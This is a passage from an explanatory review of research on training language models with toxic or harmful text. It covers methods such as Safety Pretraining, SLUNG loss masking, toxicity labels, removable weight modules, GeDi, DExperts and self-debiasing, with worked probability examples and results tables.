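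### Harmful text with an explanation

Other experiments also found that pretraining only on safe text can make a model less safe. *Safety Pretraining* tested 1.7-billion-parameter models after they had been given safety training and then fine-tuned on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one pretrained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8%. Compliance fell to 33.6% when the researchers put harmful documents back, rewritten to explain the dangers, and to 20.0% when they also added refusals and moral lessons.

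*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found much the same for base models, where safe-only data gave the least safe results under ordinary sampling. Its probes also separated safe from harmful text better when the models were trained on the rewritten and labelled material earlier. The two papers share several authors and much of their data, so they are not fully independent evidence. They also tested compliance with harmful requests, which is broader than toxic writing.

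*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested adding written reflections on safety to a model's training data, either only after pretraining or both during and after it. Adding them at both stages raised the share of unsafe responses that the model caught from 80% to 91%, but precision fell from 98% to 95%, so slightly more of its flags were false alarms. Further fine-tuning quickly erased the habit of reflecting when the model had learned it only after pretraining, but not when it had learned it at both stages.

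In all three cases, the models saw an explanation or a warning along with the harmful material. These results therefore support the general idea that a model needs some exposure to such material, but they don't support using raw abuse to provide it.

### Can bad text make later training harder?

The older worry is that pretraining on toxic text has effects that later training can't remove. Gehman and colleagues raised it in 2020, after further training on clean text failed to stop GPT-2 from continuing toxic prompts. They suggested that the model might have memorised toxic passages, or that such passages might affect it more strongly in training and be harder to unlearn.

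*Safety Pretraining* makes this a central argument, despite its finding about safe-only data. All its models seemed safe straight after safety training. After the fine-tuning on mathematics, compliance with harmful requests nearly quadrupled in the model with ordinary pretraining but rose only slightly in the model pretrained on rewritten data. The 4chan experiment didn't include such a test, so it is uncertain how long its improvements would last.

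Timing may also matter. When Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AI systems only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in bad choices survived later training. But late exposure can also help if criticism comes with it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a partly trained billion-parameter model different final batches of 500 million tokens. One copy received ordinary web pages, and another received harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

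After the same fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, the preference data from the 4chan experiment. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the web copy and by 24 in the other. The protection depended on the critiques coming last, and it almost disappeared when the final batch was a tiny part of pretraining.

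The same preference data made one set of small models less toxic and another set more willing to answer harmful requests, so a lower toxicity score after DPO, as in the 4chan results, doesn't show that a model has become safer in general.

### Tendencies and knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had success in filtering out documents related to biological weapons. To reconcile that with these results, they hypothesise that bad data can help with tendencies, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, but not with detailed scientific knowledge.

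*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a case that fits this distinction. Models pretrained on data with the medical content removed learned to refuse medical questions better than a model pretrained on unfiltered data, possibly because medical questions are easy to identify by subject, even for a model that can't answer them. Toxic text has no subject of its own. A classifier has to tell an insult from a complaint about the same person, and it may need to have seen many examples of both to do so.

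## Training a model to understand toxic text without writing it

Generating and recognising toxic text may rise together mainly because ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict all the toxic text it reads. If developers can train a model on toxic text so that it recognises such text better without generating more of it, the correlation results from the usual training method and isn't inevitable. Researchers have tried changing how a model learns from toxic tokens, labelling toxic passages and, more recently, confining unwanted knowledge to weights that they can delete.

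### Changing the loss on toxic tokens

A model uses each token of its training text twice. It learns to predict the token from the text before it, then uses the token as context for predicting the text after it. Only the first use directly teaches the model to write that token. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* introduced SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), a method that changes the first use but still lets the model use the token as context.

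A classifier first marks each token as high-risk or low-risk. For a low-risk token the loss is the ordinary one, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave the token. Training reduces the loss, so it raises p. For a high-risk token there are two versions. In the masked version the loss is zero, so the model gets no reward for predicting the token. In the unlikelihood version the loss is −log(1 − p), which grows as p rises, so training lowers p. The loss for a whole text is:

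L = −Σ [(1 − lᵢ) log pᵢ + lᵢ fᵢ]

Here lᵢ is 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for a low-risk one, and fᵢ is either 0 or log(1 − pᵢ). The term pᵢ is the probability of the token given all the tokens before it, including high-risk ones.

In the example sentence "Ann called Bob a turnip so Bob left", "turnip" stands in for a real insult. The table gives invented probabilities for the remaining words after the model has read the first four.

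| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | Masked loss | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turnip | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.29 |
| so | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bob | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| left | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Total | | 5.30 | 3.91 | 4.20 |

Ordinary training would make "turnip" more probable after "Ann called Bob a". Masking the word does not directly change its probability, and the unlikelihood loss makes it less probable. The penalty is small here because the model gave "turnip" a probability of only 0.25. If the probability were 0.9, the penalty would be 2.30.

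The other losses are the same in all three versions. To give "left" a higher probability, the model has to use the fact that Ann insulted Bob. If Ann had handed Bob a turnip, "cooked" might be a better guess than "left". Training on "left" therefore also improves how the model represents "turnip", even when the loss on "turnip" is zero.

In the actual experiment the classifier scored whole sentences, so it would have marked everything up to the full stop. The model had to learn about a toxic sentence mainly from the harmless ones that followed it.

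### Results for toxic text

The researchers took OLMo 1B, the type of model used in the 4chan experiment, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining. OLMo's developers had already filtered its data for toxicity, so the model had seen little abuse. The researchers replaced some of the documents with Reddit posts that had failed the filter, which contained about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total. Of these, 97 million were in sentences the classifier labelled non-toxic, 81 million in possibly toxic ones and 34 million in definitely toxic ones. The table shows how each model learned from the three groups of sentences.

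| Model | Non-toxic | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masked | Ordinary loss | No loss | No loss |
| Unlikelihood | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalty |

The researchers didn't penalise the possibly toxic sentences because many were harmless, and penalising them made the model slightly worse. They trained each new version three times.

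To measure generation, they gave the models 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API. To measure recognition, they trained probes on the last layer of each model to classify comments from CivilComments, and calculated the AUC.

The toxic baseline wrote much more toxic text than any other model. The original OLMo wrote the least, but its probes were the worst at recognising toxicity. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the toxic baseline and wrote less of it. If the two abilities had risen together, as the correlation suggests, the toxic baseline would have recognised toxicity best. The paper plots these scores without tabulating them, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

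The low-risk baseline recognised toxicity no better than the original model, which suggests that the improvement came from the toxic sentences and not from the informal style of a forum. The 4chan experiment lacked this kind of comparison.

After the researchers fine-tuned every model on 150,000 examples of following instructions, all of them recognised toxic text better, and the SLUNG models still had the best combination of high recognition and low toxicity.

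In a smaller experiment, with one training run per model, the researchers varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. Adding more toxic text improved recognition in both the toxic baseline and the masked model. It also increased toxic generation in both, though much less in the masked model, so masking weakened the link between the two abilities but did not remove it. The classifier probably missed some toxic sentences, which then received the ordinary loss, and a model may also learn a hostile tone from the harmless sentences around an insult.

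The unlikelihood model was worse than the masked model at predicting harmless Reddit text. Its perplexity on that text was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Penalising toxic Reddit sentences, unlike masking them, apparently made ordinary Reddit sentences harder to predict as well.

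Almost the same penalty did more harm in an earlier experiment, which applied it from the start of pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters in several ways. The model trained with the penalty was by far the hardest to prompt into writing toxic text, but it did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage.

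The SLUNG tests are also fairly lenient in two respects. The researchers had each model always output its most probable next token, so a toxic continuation that ranked second would not appear. Sampling the usual 25 random continuations per prompt would be more likely to reveal it. Also, a good probe score doesn't show that the model will use the information the probe detects when a moderator asks it about a comment.

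### Learning about people without naming them

The same researchers tried the method on a task with clearer right answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short texts about invented authors and marked the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the model questions about the authors, and another language model judged its answers.

| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
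|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often copied the name from the question. The masked model mostly wrote "he" or "she" instead, although nothing in its training penalised names. It probably learned this from the other words in the answers, which were still trained with the ordinary loss.

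The masked model gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the one with ordinary fine-tuning. Learning to write a name seems to help a model connect it with facts, so the masked model lost some understanding along with the ability to generate names. The toxicity results showed no such loss, perhaps because recognising an insult takes less detailed knowledge than recalling which books someone wrote.

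### Can the model learn to write it later?

The SLUNG researchers did not fine-tune their models on toxic text, so it's uncertain how quickly the models would start writing it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on medical text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared masking the loss on medical tokens with replacing those tokens by a blank placeholder, so that the model never saw them. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on medical articles until the models predicted medical text as well as one with ordinary pretraining.

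The comparison was RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the masked version needed about three times as much medical text to recover as the RMU version, and the version with placeholders needed about thirteen times as much. Since masking made the model less resistant than hiding the tokens did, what a model learns from a token as context evidently helps it write similar text later.

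Masking is therefore a weak safeguard for open-weight models. It is more useful to a company that keeps its weights private and wants a model that rarely writes abuse but can still recognise it.

According to probes, the medical models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as a model with ordinary pretraining, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Moderation is more like the second task, because abusive and harmless text often share a subject.

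Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, studied the two uses of a token more directly. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a GPT-2 model's training text with wrong ones, which they used only as prediction targets, only as context, or as both. Some wrong tokens were random, and others were plausible guesses by a small language model.

Yuan and colleagues found that plausible mistakes did less damage than random ones when the model had to predict them, but more when they served as context. Masking the loss on plausible mistakes did not reduce the damage, even though the researchers knew exactly where the mistakes were. Marking the same positions in the input undid about 40% of the damage. The study used wrong words, not toxic ones, but its results suggest that masking the loss on a token has little effect on how a model uses it, and that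 labelling the token in the input has more.

### Labelling toxic passages

Developers can keep the ordinary loss on toxic text but add labels that tell the model which text is toxic and which is clean. The model learns to write abuse after the toxic label and clean text after the clean label, and developers then put the clean label in front of every prompt. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of this method at the chip company NVIDIA, MEDA and INST, which the 4chan study used as comparisons.

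The researchers cut the training data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API. In MEDA, they put "toxicity: 0.5" in front of samples that scored at least 0.5, and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of those that scored below 0.1. In INST, the label was a phrase such as "This is a non-toxic post." Samples with scores in between got no label, and neither did some of the clearly toxic and non-toxic ones, so that the model also learned from ordinary text. The loss is the usual one with the label c added to the context:

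L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The table gives the toxicity probability on all the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with and without the non-toxic label. The AUC is an average over four recognition tasks, such as deciding whether a post is offensive or deliberately insulting, with 32 labelled examples in the prompt.

| Model size and training data | No label in prompt | Non-toxic label in prompt | Recognition (AUC) |
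|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, ordinary | 37% | – | 0.538 |
| 1.3 billion, filtered | 31% | – | 0.532 |
| 1.3 billion, MEDA | 34% | 16% | 0.535 |
| 1.3 billion, INST | 34% | 14% | 0.549 |
| 8.3 billion, ordinary | 35% | – | 0.547 |
| 8.3 billion, filtered | 28% | – | 0.610 |
| 8.3 billion, INST | 30% | 11% | 0.617 |

Including the label in the prompt greatly reduced toxic output. The larger INST model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 30% of prompts without the label and for 11% with it. The label was also more effective when the researchers had added it to more of the training samples. In a model with 357 million parameters, toxicity probability with the label in the prompt was 25% when they had labelled 11% of the clearly non-toxic samples, and 14% when they had labelled 90%.

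The recognition results are much weaker. The 1.3-billion-parameter models scored little better than guessing, and labelling made hardly any difference. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST raised the AUC by 0.07, but filtering raised it almost as much. If labels had taught the model to recognise toxicity, INST should have done clearly better than filtering, which removed all text scoring above the threshold.

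The benefit of filtering also seems to contradict the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering harmed recognition. Unlike Longpre and colleagues, Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced each toxic sample with a non-toxic one, so their filtered model trained on just as much text. When they removed toxic documents from a 357-million-parameter model's training data without replacing them, recognition fell by 8%. But models of that size scored about 0.5 on these tasks, so the fall may be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues' classifiers performed far above chance, so their results are a better guide to recognition.

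Prabhumoye and colleagues found that MEDA reduced toxicity probability by 36% when the labels were two fixed values, but by only 7% when they were exact Perspective API scores. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* describes MEDA as adding the exact score, so its finding that steering worked better than MEDA may be based on the less effective version.

### Labelling every sentence

Korbak and colleagues used labels at a finer scale, in a method called conditional training. They scored each sentence with Detoxify, a classifier trained on comments from Jigsaw, and placed one of two special tokens in front of it, meaning "good" or "bad". If c₁ is the token for the first sentence x₁, and so on, the loss is:

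L = −log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

The conditionally trained model started each text with the "good" token. Each model was trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile and then generated 4,096 texts without any other prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower.

In a further test, another language model wrote prompts intended to provoke toxic replies. Over ten rounds, it based new prompts on the ones that had worked best. The conditional model's replies remained up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's. But they became more toxic with each round and showed no sign of levelling off, so the model could still write abuse if the prompt was hostile enough.

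Labelling worked best when it began early. Models that had ordinary pretraining first and saw the labels only in the last half or last tenth of the data wrote considerably more toxic text than models that saw them from the start. This is evidence against leaving toxicity entirely to fine-tuning, as the Gopher team proposed for many harms, although the models were tiny by current standards. Korbak and colleagues note that a Google team later got good results by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

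After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of general language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the conditional model did about as well as the ordinary one. Labelling thus did little harm to general understanding, but GLUE doesn't test whether a model can recognise toxic text, and the study didn't measure this in any other way.

### A warning tag inside the text

*Safety Pretraining* labelled harmful passages by inserting a special warning token at random positions, equal to 5% of the passage's length, and never put the token in safe text. The model therefore learned to predict the token when the text around it was harmful.

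They used these predictions to control what the model wrote. At each step, a search procedure considers several possible continuations and checks how likely the tag is to follow each one. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most probable of the rest. This requires some ability to recognise harmful text, so here recognition directly reduces harmful generation.

When the researchers added the tag to their rewritten pretraining data, compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics fell from 20.0% to about 8%. A model given ordinary pretraining, with the tag added only in fine-tuning, complied with about 30%. The researchers conclude that the association must form during pretraining to survive later training. But the second model apparently also lacked the rewritten data, which would explain part of the gap.

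The study didn't test how accurately the tag's probability separates harmful from harmless text. Of the three labelling studies, only the one by Prabhumoye and colleagues measured recognition, and its recognition results are the least clear part of the paper. The case for training recognition and generation separately therefore depends mostly on SLUNG.

### Missing labels and wrong labels

MEDA and INST do little to reduce toxicity without their labels. When the prompt had no label, the 8.3-billion-parameter INST model was slightly more toxic than the filtered model. Anyone who has the weights can leave the label out or use the toxic one, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the toxic label would make the model write toxic text.

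A more recent method avoids the problem by labelling only the bad examples and leaving the label out afterwards. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a "quarantine" mode. Towards the end of pretraining, they gave a 120-billion-parameter model documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly in this mode but behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the prompt.

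Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but never trained on the documents. The first model still learned harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German. But prompts that resembled the quarantine prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. The method also didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and asking for bad advice in the prompt during fine-tuning worked better overall. The study concerned bad advice, but a model trained with a label for toxic text could likewise produce such text without the label.

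All these methods also depend on the classifier that supplies the labels. If it misses an abusive sentence, SLUNG trains the model to write that sentence. If it marks a harmless sentence about gay people as toxic, the masked version doesn't train the model to write the sentence, and the unlikelihood version trains it to avoid the sentence. A labelling method would teach the model to associate such sentences with abuse. None of the toxicity studies reported how these errors affected different groups.

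Even a few missed passages may matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases in English documents. In the paper's medical experiments, poor labels made filtering less effective, but developers could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold and removing more text. That works less well for toxicity, because a lower threshold also removes more harmless text about minority groups.

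### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Some newer methods control where in the network a model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the basic idea. Ordinary training lets every example adjust every weight, whereas gradient routing lets developers choose which weights each kind of example may adjust. They can then delete the weights that learned from unwanted text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) developed this into a method with two rules. Training on unwanted text updates only a reserved set of weights. During training on other text, those weights are set to zero so that the model learns to work without them. After training, developers set them to zero permanently. In tests that removed one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method tolerated labelling errors better than filtering did. Recovering the deleted knowledge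 took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after the unlearning method RMU.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a version with several removable modules, developed with the research group AE Studio. The researchers added extra neurons to each layer and assigned a group of them to each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training on virology text, the model could use its general knowledge, but only the virology neurons were updated. Switching each module on or off gives 16 configurations of the model from one training run.

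In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject and was about as hard to reverse. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did practical tasks. Anthropic had not used the method in any of its products.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge within an existing mixture-of-experts model, so developers may not have to train a new one from scratch. Such a model contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The method freezes the weights that all tokens share, then trains only a set of removable experts on hazardous text. For general text, it switches those experts off and trains only the original ones. The aim is for the original experts to lose their hazardous knowledge, so that deleting the removable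 experts eliminates it from the model.

None of these studies tested toxicity. In principle, removable weights would suit the Gopher team's two jobs, because a developer could pretrain one model with a module for toxic text, then keep the module in the classifier and delete it from the generator. SLUNG instead aims for a single model that recognises abuse but doesn't write it. Deleting the module would also weaken the generator's ability to recognise abuse, which the 4chan results suggest helps a model follow a request for polite text.

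Toxicity may also be harder to isolate than virology. Anthropic warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any such method to separate them. A model that had learned "turnip" from recipes and "Ann called Bob a" from novels could still combine them into an insult after a developer deleted the toxicity module.

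## Using a model of toxic text to detect and suppress toxicity

In 2020 and 2021, several teams ran a model of toxic text alongside a generator to make its output less toxic. Their methods work because a model that predicts toxic text well can also help to recognise it.

### From prediction to recognition

Suppose one language model has learned from toxic comments and another from clean ones. Each can give a probability to any text x, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Bayes' rule turns these into the chance that x is toxic:

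P(toxic | x) = P(toxic) × P(x | toxic) / P(x)

The same rule holds for clean text, and dividing one equation by the other removes P(x):

P(toxic | x) / P(clean | x) = [P(toxic) / P(clean)] × [P(x | toxic) / P(x | clean)]

The left side is the odds that the text is toxic. The right side contains the prior odds, which depend on how common toxic comments are, and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the text is under the toxic model than under the clean one.

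The table works through "See you tomorrow" with invented probabilities.

| Word | Toxic model | Clean model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| you | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| tomorrow | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Whole sentence | 0.00003 | 0.00025 | 0.12 |

If one comment in ten is toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The odds that this sentence is toxic are therefore 0.12/9, or about 0.013, a probability of about 1.3%.

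Both models give the sentence a tiny probability, as they would almost any sentence, so only the comparison is informative. A good generator of toxic text can therefore serve as one of the two models in a classifier, and an ordinary language model can serve as the other. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) describes a filter that uses only a model of harmful text. Its developers trained a simple language model on harmful web pages and flagged any document that the model predicted well. Such a filter may also flag harmless text made up of very common phrases.

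*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) calls a classifier generative if it works through Bayes' rule and discriminative if it estimates the label directly from the text. The RoBERTa toxicity classifier is discriminative. According to *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), it has long been known that generative classifiers learn faster but discriminative ones make fewer errors in the end. A moderation team with hundreds of thousands of labelled comments therefore has little reason to prefer a generative classifier.

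The inference fails when the probabilities are inaccurate, because small errors multiply. If the toxic model overestimates every token's probability by 5%, the likelihood ratio for a 100-token comment is about 130 times too high. The inference also fails when toxicity depends on context. "See you tomorrow" is a threat if it comes from a stalker, but the ratio is the same whoever sends it because it depends only on the wording. Giving both models the earlier messages would help only if their training examples had included such messages.

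### GeDi: checking every possible next word

In *GeDi* (2021, first released in 2020), Krause, Gotmare and colleagues applied Bayes' rule while a model was generating text. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from Jigsaw's data, putting a label in front of each, much as Korbak and colleagues later did with "good" and "bad" tokens. In GeDi, however, this small model only guides a larger one, which generates the text.

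At each step, GeDi takes every token that could come next and calculates the probability that the text would be clean with that token added. It then adjusts the larger model's probabilities:

P_new(token) ∝ P_base(token) × P(clean | text so far + token)^ω

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A higher ω makes the guidance stronger.

GeDi runs the small model twice to choose each token, once with each label, and each run gives probabilities for all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 possible next tokens. A discriminative classifier would have to process the text again for each possible token. GeDi raised the generation time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. PPLM, an earlier method that uses a classifier to adjust the generating model's internal activity, took 3.1 seconds.

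Krause and colleagues also had the problem of multiplying errors. Late in a long text, the calculated probability of toxicity was often 0 or 1 for every possible next token, which didn't help in choosing between them. They fixed this by taking the t-th root of each text's probability, where t is the number of tokens. With equal prior odds, this raises the probability that "See you tomorrow" is toxic from 11% to 33%. The result is useful for comparing candidate tokens but is no longer a realistic estimate of the probability that the text is toxic.

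The researchers chose 100 harmless-looking prompts that tended to provoke toxic continuations, and had people rate the continuations. GeDi lowered the share rated toxic from 49% to 16% for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and from 57% to 21% for GPT-3. Fluency, on a five-point scale, fell only from 4.10 to 4.07 for GPT-2 XL and from 4.32 to 4.23 for GPT-3. GeDi reduced toxicity much less when the prompts were already toxic. In an automatic test with ten continuations per prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 25% to 4% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 98% to 89% on toxic ones.

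The small model worked better for guiding GPT-2 XL than for generating text itself. When it generated the continuations using the clean label, raters found 37% of them toxic, compared with 27% when it guided GPT-2 XL under the same settings. By Perspective API's scores, its own continuations were more toxic even than those of GPT-2 XL without guidance. Krause and colleagues point out that comparing the two labels cancels whatever toxic and clean comments have in common, such as the style of a comment section, which a model keeps when it generates text directly.

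### DExperts: subtracting a toxic model's preferences

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) guided GPT-2 Large with two fine-tuned models, an "anti-expert" trained on about 160,000 toxic comments and an "expert" trained on about 1.4 million non-toxic ones.

Before a language model gives a token a probability, it calculates a score for it, called a logit. If z is the base model's logit for a token, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's, the new logit is:

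z_new = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

In terms of probabilities, this is the same as:

P_new ∝ P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

The fraction is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, for a single token. The researchers set α, the strength of the guidance, to 2.

Suppose the base model assigns equal probability to "turnip", again standing in for an insult, and "friend" as the next word. The expert gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and the anti-expert gives them 0.4 and 0.15. Combining the three models multiplies the base probability of "turnip" by (0.1/0.4)², or 1/16, and that of "friend" by (0.3/0.15)², or 4. "Friend" is now 64 times as likely as "turnip".

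GeDi converts the ratio into a probability for the whole text so far, while DExperts applies the ratio for the next token directly. DExperts chooses only from tokens that already have a fairly high probability under the base model, to prevent the experts from introducing nonsense.

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. They used GPT-2 XL to calculate the perplexity of the output, where lower is better.

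| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no guidance | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Further training on clean web text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts with the anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts with small experts | 0.118 | 38.2 |
| DExperts with large experts | 0.128 | 32.4 |

Most of the reduction in toxicity seems to have come from the toxic model, used as an anti-expert. With the anti-expert alone, toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.191, while text generated by the non-toxic expert alone had a probability of 0.464. The comparison isn't exact, because the anti-expert guided another model's text while the non-toxic expert generated its own. Using the anti-expert alone also made the output more repetitive, which adding the non-toxic expert largely prevented.

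In this test GeDi more than doubled perplexity, although raters in the GeDi study hardly noticed a change in fluency. Raters also found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2. Perplexity rises whenever a method picks a word to which an ordinary model gives a low probability, even if the word is a sensible replacement for an insult, so it probably overstates the loss of fluency. But both human studies were small, with 100 and 120 prompts.

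The human raters also saw a smaller reduction in toxicity than the table suggests. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. Most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless whichever model writes them, so raters will often see no difference, whereas toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

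An anti-expert takes little data or compute to train. Training one on about 650 toxic comments took roughly three minutes on one graphics processor and was enough to match GeDi. An anti-expert can also help guide a model whose weights are private. Liu and colleagues applied the experts they had made from GPT-2 to Ada, a version of GPT-3, although OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. This reduced the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

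### Self-diagnosis: asking the model about its own text

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) used what a model had already learned about toxicity, with no extra training. For self-diagnosis, they asked a model whether a text contained, for example, "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The Gopher team later adapted this format.

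They tested how well language models could recognise six kinds of unwanted text, including threats and profanity, in passages that GPT-2 models had written. For each kind, they used the 10,000 passages that Perspective API scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest. Accuracy rose with model size. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any of the six. GPT-2 XL averaged 72.7%, and the largest model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, averaged 87.3%.

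These models received no worked examples, so an inability to learn from examples can't explain the small models' poor results, as it might for Gopher. The small models may still have failed to understand the question. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt made almost every model perform much worse, though larger ones still did better. When the prompt asked about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models scored at chance and the larger ones did reasonably well. The test was fairly easy because it left out most borderline passages. Its labels also came from Perspective API, so a model could score well by making the same errors as the API.

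T5's result also complicates the link with toxic training data. Its developers had removed web pages containing words from a banned list, yet its largest version recognised toxic text best. But that version was about seven times the size of GPT-2 XL and was trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much the filter weakened its ability to recognise toxic text.

### Self-debiasing: lowering the words a toxic prompt favours

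Checking a finished text is wasteful if the model keeps writing toxic ones. Schick and colleagues therefore developed self-debiasing, which compares two predictions from the same model at every step. One follows the ordinary prompt. The other follows the same prompt with a sentence in front announcing that the text contains, for instance, a threat. If p is a word's ordinary probability and q its probability after the announcement, the difference is:

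Δ = p − q

The program leaves the probability of a word unchanged if its Δ is zero or more, and otherwise multiplies it by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength of the suppression. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the announcement raises a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.25, Δ is −0.2. With λ at 10, the multiplier is e^(−2), or about 0.14, which reduces the word's probability from 0.05 to about 0.007 before rescaling.

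The announcement in effect turns the model into its own anti-expert. But self-debiasing uses a difference between probabilities where DExperts uses a ratio, so it suppresses rare words less. If the announcement makes a slur ten times as likely, from 0.0001 to 0.001, even a λ of 100 lowers its probability by only 9%. The ratio in DExperts would lower it far more.

Schick and colleagues argue that simply stating that the text is not racist would backfire, because people rarely say so unless the text has something to do with racism, and because language models of the time handled negation badly. In later experiments with Gopher and Anthropic's models, a polite prompt did help larger models, so the objection may apply mainly to small ones.

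The researchers tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 especially provocative prompts, suppressing all six kinds of unwanted text together. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, so the figures aren't comparable with those for DExperts.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
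| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Banned-word list | 44.5% | – |
| Further training on clean text | 51.5% | 18.8 |

At the weakest setting, toxicity fell by a quarter with almost no downside. With λ set to 100, human raters found toxicity in 19.7% of continuations of 100 prompts, compared with 39.0% for ordinary GPT-2 XL, and judged the λ = 100 continuations slightly more fluent.

Self-debiasing is applied to each word before the rest of the sentence is generated, so it can reject a word that would have turned out harmless. It can also fail completely. When one prompt ended in the middle of a death threat, GPT-2 XL completed the threat in the same words with and without self-debiasing at λ = 10.

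Schick and colleagues also tried the method on CrowS-Pairs, the test of stereotypical sentences on which 50% means no preference. RoBERTa's score fell from 65.5% to 58.8%. The scores of two versions of BERT, an older model, fell less, from 60.5% to 56.8% and from 59.7% to 56.4%. They suggested that RoBERTa improved more because its training data contained more biased text, which helped it recognise bias. This resembles the explanation for the later 4chan results. However, RoBERTa also had more room to improve because it started with a higher score, and it remained the most biased of the three, whereas the 4chan model ended up less toxic than the clean one.

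### Keeping toxic knowledge in a separate model

These methods use knowledge of toxic text to make language models safer. Liu and colleagues found that DExperts worked better as they trained its two helper models on more comments. They could make the anti-expert as toxic as they liked, because it never wrote anything for users and the generator never learned from the comments it was trained on. Developers can therefore use the correlation between generation and recognition while largely avoiding its main drawback.

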